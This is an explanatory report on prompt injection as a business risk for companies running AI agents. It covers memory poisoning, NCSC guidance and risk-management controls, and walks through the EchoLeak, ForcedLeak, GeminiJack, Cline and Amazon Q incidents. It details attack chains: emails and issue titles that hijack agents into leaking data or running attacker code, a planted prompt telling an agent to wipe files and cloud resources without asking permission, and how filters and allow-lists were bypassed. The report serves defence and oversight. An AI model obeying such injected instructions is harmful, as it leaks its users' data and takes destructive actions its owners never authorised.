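# Prompt injection against AI agents as a business risk: incidents, controls and board oversight

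## What prompt injection is, and how companies classify risk

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. The term dates from 2022. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software weaknesses many developers use, ranks it first among attacks on such software.

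If a model only answers questions, a successful attack usually yields a wrong or embarrassing answer. But many companies have connected models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, where an attacker can do whatever the company lets the model do. So prompt injection now concerns not only security teams but also risk managers, auditors and boards. Most of the methods that these newer groups already use for events a company can't rule out, such as fraud, IT failure or the collapse of a supplier, also apply to prompt injection.

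### How an agent works

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps using tools such as email, databases, code or payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber-security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It adds that each agent has privileges, meaning permissions to act in other systems.

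Take an invented manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers. Its procurement agent reads the emails that suppliers send, edits vendor records (the entries that hold each supplier's contacts and bank account) and prepares payments, which the finance team then releases. When a supplier writes to ask about an unpaid invoice, roughly this happens:

1. An ordinary program that surrounds the model assembles one long piece of text. It contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any relevant notes from the agent's memory, and the email. This text is the context, and the model has nothing else to go on apart from what it learned in training.
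2. The model produces more text. Some of it may take the form of a tool call, a request to run an action in another system, such as looking up the invoice.
3. The surrounding program runs the call, using the login that the company gave the agent, and adds the result to the end of the context.
4. The model continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until it produces a final reply.

The program surrounding the model, not the model, sends requests to the payment system, using the permissions of the agent's account. An attacker who controls the model's output therefore gets exactly the access that account has. The payment system receives a valid request from a valid account, with no information about the text that led to it.

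A model receives everything in its context as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers insert markers to show where the company's instructions stop and the supplier's email starts, and they train models to give the instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and a cleverly worded email can overcome the model's learned tendency to favour the instructions. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. He partly blames developers, who join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a boundary existed.

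### Direct, indirect and stored attacks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. For example, a supplier might use the chat window on the manufacturer's portal to talk the agent into revealing a competitor's prices. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the agent reads, such as an email, a document or a web page. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The UK government's *AI Insights* page on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, describes the same kind of attack using images attached to emails, where the attacker hopes that the company has defended the image-processing step less well than the rest.

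The government page also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get round a model's built-in ethical and safety limits. The techniques overlap, but an employee who coaxes a model into writing something its developer forbade has jailbroken it without any outsider gaining access to anything.

Indirect injection is the main concern for the procurement agent because its job is to read mail from strangers. Risk teams call such mail untrusted content, a category that covers any input that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. It also includes invoices, supplier websites, and the free-text field in a vendor record if the supplier filled it in through a portal.

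Both kinds of attack get worse when the agent has a memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so developers of long-running agents have the system summarise earlier work, save the summary and load it again later. The attacker's text would otherwise disappear when the session ends, although any payment it caused would remain. If the text gets into the summary, it can carry over into later sessions, where the agent may treat it as established fact. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

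Suppose an email leads a company's procurement agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks and that finance has verified the new account. Three weeks later, the real supplier sends a genuine invoice. The agent loads the note and prepares a payment to the wrong account. Inspecting the invoice would reveal nothing wrong. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) covers delayed attacks like this, in which the planted text hijacks only the tool that writes to memory. The altered memory can then affect how the agent handles files, runs code or uses tools in later sessions.

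*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested memory poisoning attacks on several memory systems over long tasks spanning many sessions, and success varied substantially between systems. A company buying an agent therefore has reason to ask how its memory works. Defences against ordinary prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of such attacks. One likely reason is that many of these defences inspect outside content as it arrives, whereas a saved note looks like the agent's own work when the agent later retrieves it.

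It is less clear how often memory poisoning happens outside laboratories. Most demonstrations so far have come from security researchers, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. But in February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using the technique for advertising. They had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. When a visitor clicked, the instructions told the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction. Still, a procurement agent that has stored one supplier as trusted could favour it in every later comparison without triggering an alert.

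Kasabji advises companies to record the source and date of each stored item, let unverified items expire, and require a person to approve payments and contracts. He also points out that testing an assistant in one sitting reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory. This is a problem for companies that approve software only once, before launch.

### The NCSC's argument

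David C's post explains why security professionals are misled when they compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. The NCSC had itself encouraged the comparison two years earlier by suggesting that prompt injection might prove to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

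Programs use a language called SQL to send requests to databases. A careless website might insert a customer's text directly into an SQL command. If that text contains SQL, it can change what the command does, and the database will carry out the customer's instructions. An attacker can then read or alter the whole database through a search box.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database engine works out which table, column and comparison the query uses. The program sends the customer's text separately, and the engine treats it only as a value for the blank, never as a command. The protection therefore works whatever the text contains, and nobody has to recognise an attack.

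This cure depends on the database engine handling commands and values separately, which a language model doesn't do. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can write a prompt with a blank for the supplier's email, but the model receives only the completed prompt and processes every part of it in the same way.

Developers can still make attacks harder by scanning for injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, or marking untrusted passages. David C considers all of these worth studying and says that marking does help, but he sees them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He is less favorable to filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always reword, and he warns buyers about any product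 that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

He then proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a component tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from the programmer Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. A user asked it to save some output under the name of a file in that directory that held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user could not have done this directly. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making each request carry the authority of whoever made it. A language model processes everyone's text together, so nothing reliably shows who is behind a request it produces. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable" and argues that organisations should reduce the likelihood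 and impact of an attack because they cannot remove the weakness.

Several pieces of advice follow:

- Assume that an attacker who gets text into the context has direct use of every tool the agent can call. For the manufacturer, this means imagining a stranger at a keyboard with the procurement agent's login.
- Put the main protection in ordinary code that restricts what the system can do. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich have published designs of this type, which hold instructions and data apart outside the model.
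- Reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.
- Log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed calls may be an early sign.
- If the system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, consider that it may be a bad use for a language model.

The rule about privileges, which came out of an exchange on social media, is the strictest of these and takes away the most functionality. While a supplier's email is in the context, the procurement agent could do only what the supplier can do, such as submit an invoice or ask a question. It couldn't edit vendor records, which is half of what the manufacturer bought it to do. The person who suggested the rule conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cyber-security news site.

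The argument is weakest where it moves from "the model has no built-in distinction" to "the risk can't be mitigated". A learned distinction might become very reliable without becoming absolute, and researchers do measure how often attacks succeed. David C also hedges, writing that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. A company can act on his advice without accepting the stronger claim, because small failure rates add up when attackers can retry. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. Copies of a failed email will probably keep failing, which helps the defender, while attackers who learn from each failure do better than the formula suggests.

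People are confusable deputies too. Fraudsters were emailing false bank details to accounts clerks long before companies had agents. Companies never managed to produce clerks whom nobody could fool, so they required a phone call to the supplier and a second signature. This supports the NCSC's conclusion. Agents do differ from clerks in one way that affects likelihood. A clerk who receives a third odd email in one morning may get suspicious, whereas an agent usually handles each email separately.

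The NCSC does not appear to have revised this argument by early October 2026. In a May 2026 post, reprinted by New Business, it listed susceptibility to prompt injection among the known weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. On 20 August 2026 it published interim advice on agents, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

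The August advice is broader than the December argument because it also covers agents that go wrong with no attacker involved. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. It warns them against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards or only on careful prompting. It also distinguishes three degrees of human oversight: people approve each action beforehand, people watch and can step in, or nobody reviews the agent's actions. In all three cases, the organisation should be able to halt the agent at once, which may mean cutting its network access as well as stopping the program.

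### The vocabulary of risk

The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Companies in other industries use much the same definition, and prompt injection fits it easily. Because few companies build their own models, prompt injection is usually also a third-party risk, meaning one that reaches an organisation through its suppliers and their products. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations manage AI security within their existing cyber-security frameworks rather than separately.

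The first step is to write down what could go wrong. For the procurement agent, one harm to each of process, data and systems will do:

- **Process:** a fraudster's email leads the agent to replace the bank account in a supplier's record, and the finance team releases the next genuine payment to the fraudster.
- **Data:** the agent attaches one supplier's confidential prices to its reply to another.
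- **Systems:** the agent marks several hundred vendor records as inactive, and the purchasing system issues no orders until someone restores them.

Risk managers then estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk, first without controls and then with them. Controls are measures that make a harmful event less likely, less damaging or easier to detect. The risk before controls is called inherent risk, and the risk that remains after them is called residual risk.

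As an invented example, the manufacturer in the bank-account fraud might expect 20 attempts a year, with one in ten succeeding and each success costing £150,000.

| Controls | Successes a year | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (inherent risk) | 2 | £150,000 | £300,000 |
| Filter that halves the success rate | 1 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| £10,000 limit on total payments to a changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier | 2 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
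| Both | 1 | £10,000 | £10,000 |

Now suppose attackers learn to word their emails so that eight of the 20 get past the filter. With the filter alone, the expected loss climbs to £1.2 million. With the payment limit as well, it is £80,000. The limit holds because it sits in the payment system, where no wording can reach it. (It does need the clerk to use a phone number from somewhere other than the email or the record that the agent has just edited.)

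These figures are less certain than they look. Banks have decades of data on card fraud, but nobody has comparable data on prompt injection, so both the number of attempts and the success rate are guesses. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be, and there is no obvious cost to enter in the third column for a leak of confidential prices.

The company compares the residual risk with its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that its board has decided to accept. The manufacturer's board might accept up to £25,000 a year in payment fraud but no leak of suppliers' bank details. On the first set of figures, the payment limit alone brings the fraud within appetite. After the attackers improve, the two controls together are no longer enough, although nothing inside the company has changed. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), written for chartered accountants, repeats the NCSC's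 advice to consider both risk appetite and the agent's autonomy when choosing controls. For the manufacturer, taking away the agent's power to edit bank accounts may cost less than adding another filter.

Risk managers generally recognise four responses to a risk, which companies normally combine. A company can avoid the risk by not doing the risky thing, as the manufacturer would if it kept bank details out of the agent's reach. The NCSC is also describing avoidance when it says that some systems may be a bad use for a language model. The company can reduce the risk with controls. It can transfer the risk, usually the cost of it, to an insurer or to a supplier by contract, though the suppliers whose prices leaked will still complain to the manufacturer. Or it can accept the risk, which ought to mean that a named person with the authority to do so has looked at the residual figure and agreed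 to it. The NCSC expects some risk from prompt injection to remain whatever the controls, so any company that runs an exposed agent is accepting some risk, even if nobody has formally agreed to it.

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The managers who run a process own its risks, so the head of procurement owns the risks of the procurement agent. Risk, compliance and security specialists set standards and challenge the managers' estimates. Internal auditors, who report to the board and are independent of management, check the work of both groups.

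The NCSC's May post, as reprinted in New Business, has a more specific list for agents. Before connecting an agent to real systems or data, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The power to stop the agent is probably the hardest of these to fit into the three lines. The head of procurement owns the risk but may not know how to cut the agent's network access, while the night engineer who does know may not dare to halt a payment run. The NCSC adds that the responsible people need both the power and the incentive to intervene, but a head of procurement whose savings target depends on the agent has a reason to leave it running.

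## EchoLeak: company data exposed through a purchased assistant

AI assistants are vulnerable to prompt injection, and when a company buys one, only the vendor can fix most of that weakness. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs, is a well-documented case. In January 2025 Aim Security, a start-up that sells AI security software, found that an outsider could extract a company's internal data through Copilot by emailing an employee. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025, and the two companies disclosed it on 11 June.

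### How data could leave without a click

When an employee asks Copilot about a project, Copilot first searches everything that employee can open, including the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It then adds the passages that look relevant to the model's context along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't question a company's Copilot, but they can add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

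Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' own account of the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email holds instructions for Copilot and touches on many ordinary office subjects, so that many different questions will bring it up.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those subjects, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
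3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive item in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser requests the image in order to display it, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but they do have to ask Copilot something, so a company is more exposed the more its staff use the assistant. The attacker gets only what is in Copilot's context at that moment, which Ravia lists as the chat history, whatever Copilot has retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attacker would get little from someone who asks Copilot only about annual leave.

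Four protections stood in the way:

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier that scans incoming text | Keep injected instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Filter on links in answers | Stop the model from sending data out inside a web address | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
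| List of sites from which Copilot's page may load images | Stop the browser from contacting an attacker's server | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| References to sources in answers | Let the employee see where an answer came from | The email told its reader not to refer to it |

The link filter and the list of sites are ordinary software, the kind of control that the NCSC prefers to a model's judgement. Microsoft (2025), in a post on its defences against indirect prompt injection, calls such controls deterministic, meaning they can guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The guarantee covers only the attacks that the rule's designer thought of. The manufacturer's £10,000 payment limit is easier to get right because it checks one number in one place, whereas a web page can load outside content in many ways.

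Microsoft also requires a person to approve any Copilot action that could send content out, such as emailing it. That rule didn't help either, because loading an image doesn't require approval.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. But Willison (2025), a programmer, described it on his blog as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products that combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

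### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that Microsoft tried a fix in April and then found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He said the full repair took five months, which he considered very long for a flaw of this kind. He said this was partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn what the problem was.

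Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix reached every customer at once without anyone installing anything. For the same reason, customers spent those months exposed to a flaw they had not heard of. Vendors normally keep a flaw quiet until the fix is ready, and an earlier announcement would have shown attackers how to exploit this one.

Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks the flaw as not exploited and states that Microsoft published the entry only for transparency. The US cyber-security agency CISA also recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure, according to the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025). Aim knows of no victims. These statements probably all rest on Microsoft's own checks, which the advisory doesn't describe. Microsoft was in the best position to check, though, because stolen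 data would have passed through its Teams service.

EchoLeak was therefore a research demonstration against a real product, with no known victims. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it a "real-world" exploit in the subtitle of *EchoLeak*, their academic case study based on public material, but they too report that nobody used it against a customer.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft's score is higher because it treats the attack as crossing from one security zone into another and giving the attacker a limited ability to alter data. The database's score includes neither factor. Neither score reflects how much confidential material a particular customer had made accessible to Copilot. Customers also had no patch to install, so a security team that handles such records by installing patches would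 have closed the record immediately.

### What a customer could see, test and change

Before the disclosure, a customer could read Microsoft's documentation and download an outside firm's vulnerability assessment of Copilot. Afterwards, it could search its own records. According to Microsoft, Copilot stores employees' prompts and its replies in a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. Audit logs last up to 180 days on the standard licence and up to a year on the premium one, with longer periods available. A customer on the standard licence that searched its logs on 11 June 2025 could go back to mid-December 2024, before Aim discovered the flaw. By the end of November 2025, that customer's logs from before the fix would all have expired.

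Network logs would have been much less useful, because they would have shown an employee's browser contacting Microsoft Teams, which is routine in such companies. The customer may see even less when the assistant itself makes the outgoing request. *ShadowLeak*, a similar demonstration, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a Gmail inbox. The request came from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and device records could fail to show the theft, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

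Microsoft has also connected Copilot's injection detection to Defender, its security-monitoring product, so that attacks Copilot detects trigger alerts there. An email that gets past the classifier, as Aim's did, wouldn't trigger one.

**Testing.** A customer could check what its own staff were able to find. Microsoft advises administrators to run searches in different roles and confirm, for instance, that finance staff can't reach personnel files. Testing the classifier or the link filter was harder. Gruss said his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, an effort few customers could justify for a product they rent.

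Copilot can open only what the employee using it can open. This limits the damage from an injection, as Microsoft says, but in many companies staff can open far more than they need. Microsoft warns that overshared content increases the risk. Administrators can restrict access to internal sites, narrow the set of sites that Copilot searches, and label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them.

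EchoLeak's discoverers give conflicting accounts of whether customers could have prevented it. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". But in a question-and-answer page titled *EchoLeak*, Aim Security blames Copilot's default configuration and says companies can apply data-loss labels or tell Copilot to ignore external emails.

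Labels would have reduced what leaked without stopping the attack, so they are compatible with Ravia's claim. Ignoring external email is harder to reconcile with it, because an attack that arrives by email fails if Copilot never reads the email. One possible explanation is that the setting did not exist while the flaw was open. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They also argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer internal questions. Their matrix of defences lists a similar rule as failing against the zero-click version, but the matrix is theoretical and the argument in their text is more convincing.

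Either way, this setting makes the assistant less useful, because it can't summarise messages from customers or suppliers if it ignores outside mail. Those summaries may be most of its value to staff who deal with outsiders.

A customer's own outbound restrictions would have done little to stop the leak, because the data would have left through a Microsoft service that any company using Teams has to allow. Microsoft also controlled the classifier, the link filter and the list of sites that Copilot's page trusted, and it decided when to tell customers.

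### ForcedLeak and GeminiJack

Noma Security, another firm that researches AI flaws, found similar weaknesses in products from Salesforce and Google later in 2025. These weaknesses differ from EchoLeak mainly in who could plant the text and how much the customer had to do afterwards.

ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a public form on a company's website and stores each reply as a sales lead. Anyone could put hidden instructions in the form, and the agent would process them when it later handled the lead. The data could then leave through an internet domain that was still on Salesforce's list of approved addresses although its registration had expired, so an attacker could have taken it over. EchoLeak also relied on an address that should not have been approved.

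The Hacker News (2025) dates Noma's report to 28 July and gives a severity of 9.4. Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September, six weeks later, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and blocked agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Hackread also passes on advice that customers enforce the list of trusted addresses and search their existing leads for unusual submissions. Only the customer can sensibly do that search, because it knows what a normal enquiry looks like. A vendor's patch blocks the leak but can leave the attacker's text in the customer's database, where another agent might read it.

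GeminiJack affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for company data, and Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search tools. An attacker could exploit the flaw through an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. In an example from Noma, quoted by SecurityWeek, an outsider shares a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later runs an ordinary search on budgets, the assistant reads that document along with the other results. According to TechRepublic's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, the attacker needed no inside knowledge, because general words such as "salary" or "acquisition" were enough to steer the search towards sensitive files.

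Noma reported GeminiJack in June 2025 and Google had resolved it by November. Google separated Vertex AI Search from the parts of Gemini that follow instructions, a design change that is probably sturdier than another filter. But Noma told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so customers largely have to trust that the fix works.

All three cases were research demonstrations, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them. Lists of incidents sometimes count such demonstrations as breaches. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes on the security of machine accounts, files ForcedLeak under "Breaches seen in the wild", although the press accounts describe only what attackers could have done. A risk manager who counted the three as breaches would overstate how often such thefts happen. The cases do show that such attacks are possible, because a competent team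 can get past the protections of three large vendors.

### Writing the risk entry

The main loss is confidentiality, and it can't be reversed. The manufacturer can cap a fraudulent payment and sometimes recover the money, but it can't undo the disclosure once a competitor has seen its price list.

An attack can expose more data when staff have access to files they don't need. Suppose the manufacturer buys Copilot for 600 office staff, and all of them can open an old folder of supplier prices that only 15 buyers need. An attacker emails all 600. While the flaw is open, 20% of the buyers and 2% of the other staff ask Copilot a question that brings up both the email and the prices, and the attack works each time.

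| Who can open the price folder | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 600 staff | about 15 | almost 100% |
| The 15 buyers | 3 | 96% |
| The 15 buyers, with Copilot barred from the folder | 0 | 0% |

Tidying up permissions removes four-fifths of the leaks, but the price list still has a 96% chance of getting out, because the people who need it are the ones who ask about it. (The 96% is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, which treats the buyers as independent.) Permissions protect files better when the targeted employee has no reason to see them. To prevent the prices from leaking, the company has to keep them out of the assistant, but buyers then lose its help with the files they consult most. The estimate of zero for this option also assumes that nobody has pasted the prices into an unlabelled email.

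Fixes depend on the vendor, so the entry should stay open after each one. A later Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, could have exposed emails and authentication codes through a crafted link until Microsoft patched it, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor. Varonis, the security firm that found SearchLeak, also found another Copilot leak, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* again says that customers don't need to do anything.

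"No customer action" applies only to the patch. The manufacturer still has to decide which files Copilot may read, how long to keep Copilot's logs, and who will search them when the next flaw becomes public. Contract terms may give it earlier warning. In an emergency, it can only switch Copilot off, either for everyone or for the staff with the most sensitive access, but it can do that without waiting for the vendor's diagnosis.

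## Cline and Amazon Q: unauthorised changes through coding agents

Coding agents write software, and most can also run commands on the computer they work on. An attacker who controls one can therefore change files, programs and cloud systems, whereas EchoLeak only allowed data to leak from an office assistant. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, probably after planting text that was read by another agent Cline's developers used. In July 2025 an official release of Amazon's coding assistant contained a prompt, inserted by an outsider, to wipe users' computers.

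Software teams normally prevent unauthorised changes through change management. Someone requests a change, a second person reviews it, and someone with authority approves it. The team then releases it and keeps the old version so it can reverse the change.

### How a public issue reached Cline's publishing tokens

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Anyone with a free account can open an issue there, which is a public note reporting a bug or asking for a feature. On 21 December 2025 the team added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude model, to read each new issue and write a first response. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, describes how a stranger could turn this agent against the company:

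1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title. GitHub starts the agent automatically, and the title becomes part of the agent's prompt.
2. The agent follows the instructions and installs a software package that the attacker has prepared. The package runs the attacker's code during installation, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
3. That code floods the project's cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. GitHub deletes the genuine files to make room, and the attacker's code puts altered ones in their place.
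4. At about 2 a.m. UTC another job builds Cline's nightly version, a test release for early users. It loads the altered files, and the attacker's code can then read the tokens (digital keys) that Cline uses to publish software.

The agent never held those tokens. It could read the code and write on issues, and the only secret it could access directly was its Claude API key. A reviewer who checked the agent's permissions would have found little to object to, apart from its ability to run any command. The danger came from the cache, which the agent shared with a more privileged job.

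Three tokens became reachable, two for online marketplaces for code editor extensions and one for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline kept them for nightly versions, but they also worked for ordinary releases because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to a product, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, and editors often update extensions automatically.

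Khan tried the first stage on a copy of the project, and the agent ran his code every time.

### The wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Saoud Rizwan, 2026). Khan remarks that Cline advertised compliance with SOC 2, a widely used security audit standard, while nobody seemed to be reading its security inbox. A prospective customer could email a vendor's security address to check whether anyone replies.

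Cline then began replacing its tokens, but an employee deleted the wrong npm token. The team checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything and found no unauthorised releases.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the same machine. Cline issued a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later, about eight hours after it was published. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's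 *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected may well be lower. The attacker published nothing through Cline's editor extension, which has far more users.

Prompt injection is the likely but unproven cause. Khan noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February that resembled the traces of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's test prompt before he disclosed the flaw, then used it on Cline's agent. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the npm token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after the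 disclosure. That can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the agent by then. The attacker probably stole the token earlier and waited.

People also disagree about how serious it was. Rizwan calls the effect on users low, and Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), agrees, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* objects to the low rating and puts the severity "as high as it gets". The low rating reflects the actual harm, which was small, while the high one reflects the potential harm. The same token could have delivered a password-stealing program to everyone who downloaded version 2.3.0. A risk manager would do best to record both the actual and the plausible loss.

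### The wiping prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, but the number of people who received the tampered version isn't public.

Here the attacker got in without fooling any AI system. AWS keeps the extension's code on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes through a pull request. An AWS service called CodeBuild automatically built and tested the proposed code. AWS (2025) explained that this code could read the memory of the machine building it and extract the token that CodeBuild used to access the project's code repository. The token let its holder change the code as well as read it. The attacker took tokens for two AWS projects, including the one that contains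 the Q extension.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records to reconstruct what happened next. On 13 July 2025 an account added a file containing the prompt. Twenty minutes later it altered the script that packages the extension to fetch this file, but only when building a version for the public. Tests therefore ran on clean code. The attacker also reused the description of another developer's harmless change, which made the alteration look routine. Four days later AWS released version 1.84.0 containing the attacker's code.

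The prompt told an agent to return the computer to a nearly new state by deleting its files, and to delete the user's cloud resources as well. When the editor loaded the extension, the planted code was supposed to start Q's command-line agent with this prompt, set to trust every tool and never pause for the user's permission. On a developer's machine logged in to a company's cloud account, the agent could have reached servers and stored data far beyond the machine.

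The attack failed because the planted code contained a syntax error, a mistake in the code's grammar. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling Q. SC Media reports that the hacker told 404 Media the defect was deliberate, a warning to see whether Amazon would admit to bad security, but nobody can check this claim. Even without the error, the attack would have needed the command-line agent on the victim's machine and a model that followed the planted instructions. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* described the actual risk of wiped computers as low. AWS had put none of these obstacles in place to protect its releases, so the lack of damage is weak evidence that its release process was sound.

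AWS removed the planted code on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after the compromised one. Three people reviewed the removal, which Zenity Labs found unusual for the project, so the team presumably knew something was wrong. But AWS did not publish its first bulletin until 23 July, hours after 404 Media broke the story. The early wording, copied in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), described a change that someone had "attempted" and said it had not affected end users.

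Two days later AWS revised the text. In *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS confirmed that the malicious code went out to customers, blamed a token with too much access, and told customers to remove every copy of version 1.84.0. AWS maintains that no customer lost data. McLaughlin wrote in The Information that the hacker had aimed to test Amazon's openness, and concluded that "AWS failed the test". A customer that relied on the first bulletin might have left the malicious version installed for two more days.

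### Where the usual checks were missing

| Step | Cline, February 2026 | Amazon Q, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Anyone could start the agent by opening an issue | An outsider's pull request started an automatic build |
| Review | Nobody read the issue before the agent acted on it | The public record doesn't show who, if anyone, reviewed the change to the packaging script |
| Approval | Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the token worked without it | AWS's process included the change in the release automatically |
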